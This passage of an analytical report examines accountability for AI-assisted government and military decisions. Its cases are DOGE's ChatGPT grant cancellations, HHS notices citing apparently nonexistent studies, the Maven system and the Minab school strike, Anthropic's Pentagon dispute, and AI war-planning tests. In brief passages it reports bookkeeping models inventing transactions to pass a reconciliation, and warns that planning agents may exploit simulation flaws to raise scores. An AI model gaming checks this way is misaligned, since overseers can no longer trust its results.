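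The government argued that ChatGPT had done any sorting by viewpoint, so there was no constitutional problem. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and decided that a connection to DEI would count against a project, then adopted the answers and acted on them. In his testimony, Fox defended one of the answers, agreeing that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI". McMahon compared the government's excuse to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the chatbot.

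She relied on both DOGE's control over what ChatGPT was asked and the fact that people at DOGE acted on its answers. If an agent cancelled grants by itself, only the first point would apply, because no official would have adopted each answer. That point should be enough to hold the agency responsible, because an agency that chooses an agent, gives it instructions and lets it send letters has decided how to treat the people who receive them.

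The ruling does not make it illegal to use ChatGPT to review grants, even badly. McMahon found many of the classifications absurd, but she held that their coherence did not matter. Officials had set out to remove projects with a viewpoint they disliked, and doing so would have broken the same rule even if a perfectly accurate AI system or a careful human reader had classified the projects. She did not decide whether the process was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs would have gained nothing more by winning on that ground.

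### The studies that nobody could find

Three months later, a court in Washington decided a case under arbitrary-and-capricious review. Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010, and three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous studies have shown to work. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two funding notices that required applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body functions. Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State and two non-profit organisations sued.

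According to the plaintiffs' declaration, five of the seven articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that studies which appear not to exist, or not to support the claim, are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI, and people also get references wrong or invent them.

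He did not need to know who or what had written them. The test comes from the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency acts arbitrarily if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignores an important part of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

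A judge may not overturn a policy merely because he would have chosen a different one, but he must assess it by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The government's lawyers told Cooper that not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. He rejected that argument because the notices required both.

Cooper concluded that HHS's policy was probably arbitrary and capricious. HHS admitted in its own notice that there was a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, yet it demanded the subject from programmes that by law had to copy proven ones. Congress had also separately set aside $35 million for teaching abstinence alone, which suggested that the main programme was meant to be broader. HHS had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier approach, and it did not define "normalize" when it told applicants not to normalize teenage sex. The false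 references were a small part of Cooper's reasoning, and he would probably have reached the same result if all seven articles had been real.

Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stopped HHS from applying the new policy while the case continues, but did not restore the cancelled grants. Cooper was unsure whether his court could restore them or whether only the Court of Federal Claims, which handles disputes over government contracts, could do so. Education Week (2026) reported that HHS's lawyers had argued the cancellations caused "at most transient economic harms". But one of the plaintiffs, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, had already begun laying off staff, and King County expected to run out of money within two months for a study that had taken three years. The government may appeal against the order, but Georgetown Law's list of major filings showed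 no appeal by mid-September, when the two sides were arguing over a request to hold the programme's funds.

### What the plaintiffs needed in order to win

The humanities grantees could prove what ChatGPT had done because a spreadsheet preserved Fox's question and the answers. If he had copied only the word "yes" into his list, a court might have assumed that a person had considered each project.

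The spreadsheet came out only through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The government first handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI, and wrongly told the court that the record was complete. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more. Early in the case, she had not been persuaded that the plaintiffs would probably win their claim that DOGE lacked authority. They won it because the new evidence let them show who had made the lists and sent the letters.

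The plaintiffs also needed standing, meaning a concrete injury, and a scholar who had lost a $60,000 grant clearly had one. The government had to open its files because a court reviewing an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act is entitled to the whole record behind it. The plaintiffs therefore got much of their best evidence through their claim under that Act, which McMahon never decided.

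The counties had an easier job because HHS had published its reasons. Anyone with a library account could look up seven articles without a court order or any knowledge of how HHS had written the notices. A duty to publish reasons and sources is therefore a useful check on AI-written work, even when the agency says nothing about AI. Readers can catch invented sources this way much more easily than a real study that the AI left out.

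### Whether the institution's liability settles who was responsible

When a court treats an AI system's output as the institution's own, people who have lost money know to sue the institution and do not have to work out whether the fault lay with the model, the person who wrote the prompt or the person who signed the letter.

This does not fill the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described, in which nobody could have foreseen or controlled what a machine did. The humanities case had no such gap, because anybody who read the answer about the whale skeleton could have seen that it was silly, and people at DOGE had the power to ignore it. Suppose instead that an agency tests a system well, but the system misreads one application in a thousand in a way that a careful official cannot detect. McMahon's reasoning would still make the decision the agency's own, which seems fair to the applicant,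 who had even less control over the system. But that would not mean the official deserved blame, because it can be sensible to assign liability for an error even when nobody did wrong.

It can also leave people who did do wrong facing few consequences. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so the judgment is in effect against the government and neither man has to pay anything himself. McDonald, whose name was on the letters, could easily have taken the blame in their place, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, but McMahon called his signature "a fig leaf" and looked instead at who had drawn up the list. In the HHS case, Cooper could rule without finding out who had put the false references into the notices. That saved time, but HHS could produce its next notice in the same way.

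### Where this route is closed

Even the grantees who won had to wait more than a year. Elizabeth Kadetsky's grant, for a book about a temple theft, required her to take a year's leave from her university. It was due to run from May 2025 to the end of April 2026, and had expired by the time McMahon ruled. An earlier injunction had stopped the government from committing the money elsewhere, but McMahon acknowledged that getting an order to pay it might require a separate lawsuit.

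Many people affected by an AI system's advice will never get that far. If an official asks a chatbot what to do and saves nothing, there may be no record. Even saved records can be unavailable to the public. The government told the Supreme Court that DOGE only gave advice and was therefore exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. In the humanities case, the evidence showed that DOGE had made the decisions. If Fox had only advised McDonald, the claim that DOGE exceeded its powers would have failed, although the free speech claim might have survived.

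Private organisations have even more freedom. A charitable foundation could ask ChatGPT the same question and drop the same scholars without violating the First Amendment or the Administrative Procedure Act, because both apply only to government. Its grantees might have a claim under contract or anti-discrimination law, but the foundation would usually have no general duty to explain its decision. Most American employers can also dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so a worker dismissed on an AI manager's advice may have no explanation to challenge.

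Military decisions are the hardest to challenge in court. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover military authority exercised in the field in time of war, and the government can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a case. A family whose house is on a target list is also told nothing, whereas the humanities grantees received a letter, though a misleading one.

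## Military operations: the Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the US military struck more than 1,000 targets. Planners of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled software platform, to find targets, choose weapons and track the results. One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

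### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images from one commercial satellite company. Google, an early partner in the project, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data analysis company Palantir became the main contractor.

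Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, and shows it on one map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was already using 179 sources in 2024. Computer vision software, trained to recognise objects in images, puts a yellow box around anything that might be a target, such as a missile launcher. Analysts are responsible for confirming or correcting the label.

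An operator can then select a target, and another program lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by time, distance and fuel. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving the data between them by hand.

Palantir later added large language models, which Anthropic supplied until 2026. They let an analyst ask questions about the battlefield in ordinary English. A former technology chief of Maven says they can also look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections and help to develop courses of action, which are candidate plans for a commander. The two kinds of model can fail differently. Computer vision might mistake a lorry for a launcher, while a language model might leave an important sentence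 out of a summary.

Accounts differ on what Claude did in the Iran war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps operators work with Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Defense One's account seems more likely, because Maven could detect objects and combine data before it had a language model. But if Claude summarised and sorted what the other parts had found, an operator might not have noticed much difference between that and recommending targets.

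Defense One also lists the steps of targeting, as described by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the possible consequences of a strike. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for individual units. Maven can speed up several of these steps, but Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target.

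Maven is a decision support system, and people approved the strikes in Iran. But the person who approves a strike usually can't visit the target building, so she relies on the database to know what it is.

### A permanent programme with more uses

By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for Maven. These commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region, such as the Pacific, or manage a function, such as transport. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Many of these users may not be involved in choosing targets.

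On 9 March 2026, in the war's second week, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", an approved programme with its own place in the defence budget. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), Feinberg wrote that this would provide stable funding. He also moved Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, to Stanley's office. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget year.

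Stanley's office wants to use Maven for much more than targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that the Pentagon is adding data on supplies, budgets and the readiness of its forces. A force that can choose 1,000 targets in a day can also run out of missiles quickly. Stanley said the Iran war had shown that commanders need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of their munitions.

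In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) make a similar argument about artillery ammunition. Working out who needs shells, where the shells are and which lorries can deliver them takes a lot of coordination, and software could help. They found that the main obstacle is the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If one unit's spreadsheet is out of date, Maven could send ammunition to the wrong place, and the planner who approves the delivery may have no reason to doubt the number on the screen.

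Stanley says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This saves work, but it also removes some chances to notice a mistake, because an analyst copying a target from one system to another might have seen that their records didn't match.

### Twenty people for the work of 2,000

Supporters of Maven often claim that it lets 20 people do targeting work that once needed 2,000. The figure comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that tested Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The Corps's first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 Maven was central to how the Corps chose targets.

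The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, analysed the results with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in 2024. They compared the Corps' targeting cell of about 20 people with the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They concluded that the smaller cell could match the performance of the Iraq cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history.

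Neither group sells Maven, so this is better evidence than a vendor's claim. But it compares an exercise with a real war, where the enemy hides and reports contradict each other. Satellites, networks and weapons also improved over the nearly 20 years between the two cells, so AI can't account for the whole difference. The ratio also doesn't show how often either cell chose a wrong target.

The count of 20 also covers only the targeting cell, which can work quickly only if other people have collected the intelligence and kept the databases up to date. The claim has become broader as people have repeated it. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Chad Wahlquist, Maven's chief architect at Palantir, said that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 "intelligence officers". He was citing "stats" he had seen, so his statement does not confirm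 the original figure.

### How much time a reviewer has

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using a "variety" of AI tools in the war, without naming them. He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. The *Washington Post* reported that the military was using AI to gather intelligence, pick targets, plan missions and assess damage. Neither account shows how many of the first day's targets had been proposed by Maven and how many had been chosen by planners years earlier.

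They also don't show how many people reviewed the targets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten reviewers were on duty at all hours. In 24 hours they would have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets, without breaks. If two people had to check every target, each would have 7.2 minutes per target. DOGE's plan for deleting regulations allowed 12 minutes of review per proposal.

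The actual time per target might be much higher, because a military can prepare for the first day of a war in advance. If the same ten people had started 30 days earlier, they would have had about seven hours for each target. The pace also slowed after the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. At that average of about 342 a day, the ten people would have 42 minutes for each target.

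Reviewers have less time to check targets that appear during the fighting. Sandboxx reports that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If it did, ten reviewers splitting the targets among them would have 36 seconds for each one.

The time a reviewer needs depends on what she is checking. Comparing a building's coordinates with a no-strike list takes a minute or two. Checking whether a building listed as a barracks ten years ago is still one could mean ordering new images or calling another agency. A reviewer who assumes the database is current will do only the first check, however much time she has.

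### The school in Minab

The school, Shajarah Tayyebeh, stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The building had once been part of the base but was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

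The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the school strike in March, after an early assessment pointed to a US missile. The first explanation was that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given CENTCOM an outdated record in which it had labelled the school as a target, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error probably was.

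Later reports described how the main targeting database still listed the school as a military site when the planners used it. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings at the site years before the war. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. But the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

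Bloomberg's sources also described a role for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They said some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the administration's order to open with an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

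Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, CENTCOM's staff thought Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, while Palantir thought that was the staff's job. This gap in oversight could have existed even if every part of Maven worked as designed. One of Bloomberg's sources said Palantir has since built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

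The early statement that AI was unlikely to be the cause and the later reports of over-reliance could both be true. The wrong label was older than Maven's language models, and the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. AI may still have contributed through automation bias, because people who expected the software to catch old intelligence had less reason to look for it themselves. But this account comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. It is also unknown whether Claude processed any information about the school.

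A reviewer who opened a recent image of the site would probably have noticed a playground in less than 14 minutes. The planners needed a reason to open a recent image, and the analyst's note would have given them that reason. Linking the two databases might have helped more than doubling the number of reviewers.

The public can't yet check any of this. According to Egypt Independent, CENTCOM received the findings of an independent investigation in April. But in October, The Straits Times reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The House and Senate have both drafted provisions that would force the report's release.

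*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Armed forces have therefore made similar errors without Maven. The Pentagon also decided how fast the campaign would go, how many people would check the targets and which databases would be connected, so it should answer for the result whatever the software did.

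A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. Its report is not binding.

### The case for faster analysis

Commanders argue that AI gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that his analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that is 18 minutes of analysis. Suppose Maven cut data collection to five hours, leaving five for analysis, almost 17 times as much as before. An analyst who handled ten times as many targets would still have more time for each than she used to. If she handled a hundred times as many, as the comparison of 20 people with 2,000 implies, she would have about a sixth as much time for each.

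AI can therefore make targeting more or less careful, depending on how commanders use the time it saves. On the first day in Iran, they used much of it to strike more targets. CSIS describes the 1,000 strikes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. There can be good reasons to strike more targets early, since an air defence battery that survives the first day may shoot down a pilot on the second. But an admiral who promises both more speed and fewer errors needs to show that each target still gets enough attention.

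Maven could also prevent some errors directly. If someone had connected the 2019 note to the targeting database, a program could have flagged the conflict in seconds. Computers are well suited to checking every target against every available record, just as they are to finding wrong cross-references in regulations.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, before the war, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since its early exercises, which is plausible, but this is a general judgement rather than a new measurement. More accurate object recognition would not have saved the school, because the problem was an old record rather than a misread image.

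### Why the autonomous weapons directive mostly leaves Maven out

The Pentagon's main policy on AI weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test such weapons realistically, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use.

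Under this definition, a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it identifies as a tank is an autonomous weapon, but a Tomahawk, the cruise missile that hit the school, is not when it flies to a place that people have selected. Maven is software that helps people decide where to send a weapon, not a weapon itself, so the directive's special approval process does not normally apply to it. The directive does cover some similar functions, such as pointing out possible targets to an operator, when they are part of a weapon system.

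Maven must still comply with the law of war and with the Pentagon's targeting procedures and general rules on AI. But these don't require senior officials to approve it, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does for a drone that chooses its own targets. The directive focuses on machines that kill without a human decision and less on people who approve a machine's suggestions too quickly, although a wrong suggestion that somebody approves can kill just as many people.

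The distinction depends on the person who selects the target. Maven can already send orders electronically to the systems that control artillery, and in a 2020 test it sent them to a rocket launcher. If the Pentagon let targets pass from the yellow box to the launcher without a person selecting them, Maven and the launcher together would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, even though the software might barely change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

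The Pentagon is considering a larger role for AI in choosing targets. In April 2026 it approved new guidance on how the armed forces choose them, which Bloomberg obtained. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the guidance describes current practice as having a human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and has a new section on reducing harm to civilians. Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

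Both statements can be accurate, because the official was describing the present and the guidance concerns the future. The directive may also change. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's article. That deadline passed in September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revision.

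### Anthropic's conditions of use

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were renegotiating a contract from July 2025. The Pentagon wanted the right to put Claude to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop two conditions the Pentagon had previously accepted, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

On 3 March, the fourth day of the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The label normally suggests that an enemy might sabotage a supplier's products, and the Pentagon had never given it to an American company. It let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work and its contractors' defence work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

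Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled that Hegseth had misused the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. It also found that he had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court permanently blocked the designation under the first law.

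In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a product, and the majority held that the person need not have hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence for this risk. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

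The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Anthropic's training of the model could still constrain operations. That reasoning could affect other suppliers, because the major AI developers all train their models to refuse some requests.

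Anthropic has asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

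The Pentagon reasonably argues that a private company should not decide which military operations go ahead. Voters can't remove Anthropic's managers, and a commander can't negotiate terms of use during a battle. But setting conditions before signing a contract is more ordinary than deciding on operations, and the Pentagon can buy from another company. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply AI for its classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that replacing Claude was difficult because the department had relied on a single AI vendor, and he promised not to let that happen again. The designation went further than changing suppliers because it also affects what other companies may use in their defence work.

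A contract for "any lawful use" sets no limits beyond the law, and no US statute bans autonomous weapons in general. Directive 3000.09 restricts them, but the Pentagon wrote it and can change it. If suppliers set no conditions and Congress did not act, the Pentagon would largely set its own limits. Congress has a better claim than the Pentagon or its suppliers to decide what the military may do with AI, because its members answer to voters and its laws would apply to every supplier.

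Anthropic's two conditions would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. People selected the targets in Iran, so Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon, and Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for this kind of planning.

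## War plans and war games: AI that proposes courses of action

Maven helps a military staff find and strike individual targets. Staff officers must also write a plan for the whole operation that sets out what the strikes are for, which forces will take part and what to do if the enemy responds unexpectedly. The US military has begun using AI agents to draft parts of such plans and to test them in war games.

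### How a staff makes a plan

Suppose a headquarters has six days to move 2,000 soldiers to a friendly island before an enemy fleet can blockade it. The staff begin with mission analysis, in which they work out what the order requires, which forces are available and what the enemy will probably do. They also write down their assumptions about anything they don't know, such as whether a neighbouring country will let American tanker aircraft use its airfields.

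Next, they develop several courses of action, such as flying all the soldiers in, sending them by ship, or flying the soldiers and shipping their heavy equipment. Under US doctrine, each option must be able to achieve the mission with the available forces at an acceptable cost. The options must also differ enough to give the commander a real choice.

The staff then war-game each option. One officer describes the first move, another answers as the enemy would, and the first responds. They go through the whole plan like this and note where it runs short of fuel, time or aircraft. Afterwards they compare the options by criteria such as speed and expected losses. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander approves an option, the staff write the orders.

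Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that staff officers spend hundreds of hours collecting data, such as the load limits of bridges and the stocks of spare parts, from incompatible computer systems. That leaves less time for war games, so they may examine only a few options.

### What Thunderforge automates

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, hired Scale AI to build a planning system called Thunderforge, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, war-game courses of action automatically and compare their risks. Those tasks include some of the work in every planning step except the commander's decision. Scale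 AI promised that its tools would be "always under human oversight".

Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Pacific Command, then called Indo-Pacific Command, was preparing to use Thunderforge in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reported that the command tested some of Thunderforge's functions that June and that the project was still at an early stage. The article described several agents that criticise a plan from the viewpoint of different parts of the military and flag weaknesses human planners have missed.

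By October 2026, Thunderforge was in use at Pacific Command and European Command, according to a Breaking Defense item summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). It is unclear how much of the commands' real planning depends on it. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to Congress in May, describes projects involving AI agents at both commands but does not mention Thunderforge.

The same Breaking Defense item reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster in an independent test, and that their work was as good as or better than that of control groups. A test with control groups is better evidence than most vendors offer, but the item promotes an eBook by Scale AI and doesn't name the organisation that ran the test. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the eBook, Scale AI promises to cut "strategic and operational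 planning time by 36%". However, the reported 36% gain was in mission analysis, which is only one step of planning. If that step takes a quarter of the planning time and the other steps take as long as before, planning as a whole gets only 9% shorter.

### When one system writes the options and ranks them

The contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk describes AI agents that simulate war games and "refine proposed courses of action". Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a Scale AI blog post, say the agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions and validate the courses of action. This could work well for assumptions that somebody has told the agents to vary, such as the weather or a ship's speed, but it can't test an assumption that nobody noticed.

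Suppose the system writes three plans for the island, and all three use the neighbour's airfields because a database lists them as available. The simulation relies on the same database. Over 10,000 runs each, the plans succeed in 70%, 80% and 90% of runs in the simulation. With that many runs, chance alone would probably shift the 90% figure by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

But suppose there is a 40% chance that the neighbour refuses, and that all three plans fail without the airfields. The best plan's real chance of success is then 0.6 × 90%, or 54%. A slower plan that avoids the airfields and works 65% of the time would be better, but it isn't among the options, and the simulation would rank it last if somebody added it.

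The commander can read all three plans carefully, question the staff and choose without pressure, so she is formally a human in the loop. But nothing she has been shown gives her a reason to ask about the airfields, and running another 10,000 simulations would only make the wrong figure look more certain.

Refining the plans can make this worse. If agents keep adjusting a plan to raise its score, they may exploit mistakes in the simulation. For example, a simulation that ignores the time needed to unload ships in rough seas will favour plans that depend on doing so. The bookkeeping models did something similar when they invented transactions to pass a bank reconciliation.

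Human staffs have this problem too, since the officers who wrote a plan often war-game it themselves. In Millennium Challenge, a huge American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. People know about this partly because Van Riper quit his role and complained publicly, which doesn't usually happen when the enemy is simulated.

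Some features of Thunderforge could help. Scale AI wants to use agents with different tools and methods. These agents should be less likely to make the same mistake, unless they all start with the same faulty database. Physics-based simulations can show that a tanker aircraft doesn't have enough fuel, but not whether a foreign government will let it land.

A staff could reduce the risk by listing the main assumptions before seeing the AI's options, and by requiring at least one plan that would still work if the most doubtful assumption were false. People who had no part in writing the plans could also set up the simulation. Unfortunately, AI agents are already taking over that job. According to *Media Monitor*, they can now build a scenario in hours, while specialists used to need weeks of coding.

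### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more detail about how good AI-written plans are. In 2025 it began a series of experiments in Nevada called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). These involved battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, so the plans were much smaller than those for a whole campaign.

For DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, seven software teams, six from companies and one from the Air Force, had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many options per minute.

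The software was about as accurate as people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a plan might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target. A reviewer needs to know both the weapon and the weather forecast to catch that mistake.

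Equal accuracy is also less reassuring when there are so many more plans to check. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. If 30% of 6,000 solutions were bad, an officer would have 1,800 bad ones to find, and checking all 6,000 at a minute each would take 100 hours. She would probably look only at the few the software ranked highest, so she would be trusting its ranking as well as its plans.

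DASH 3, in September 2025, covered a wider range of problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Seven teams again supplied the tools, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically needed about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, while AI systems could do it in under a minute. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those written by people.

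Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not define "viable and tactically valid" or give the number of human crews. The phrase suggests that a plan could be carried out and made tactical sense, but such a plan may not be the best one or even a wise one. The Air Force ran the project, hoped the tools would succeed, and judged the plans itself. It also compared the best of several tools with people in general. A fairer comparison would have matched the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

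Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. One airman had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, but the developers of the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written passages for their software. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

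The result also doesn't show that the software had learned to allow for clouds. The simulation could not fully represent the weather, so people added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

The gap between 97% good plans from the best tool and 48% from the crews is still large, and AI probably does have an advantage when people have only an hour to absorb unfamiliar information. But the better tool would be harder to supervise, like the reliable machines Bainbridge described, because an officer who finds a fault in only one plan in 33 may stop checking.

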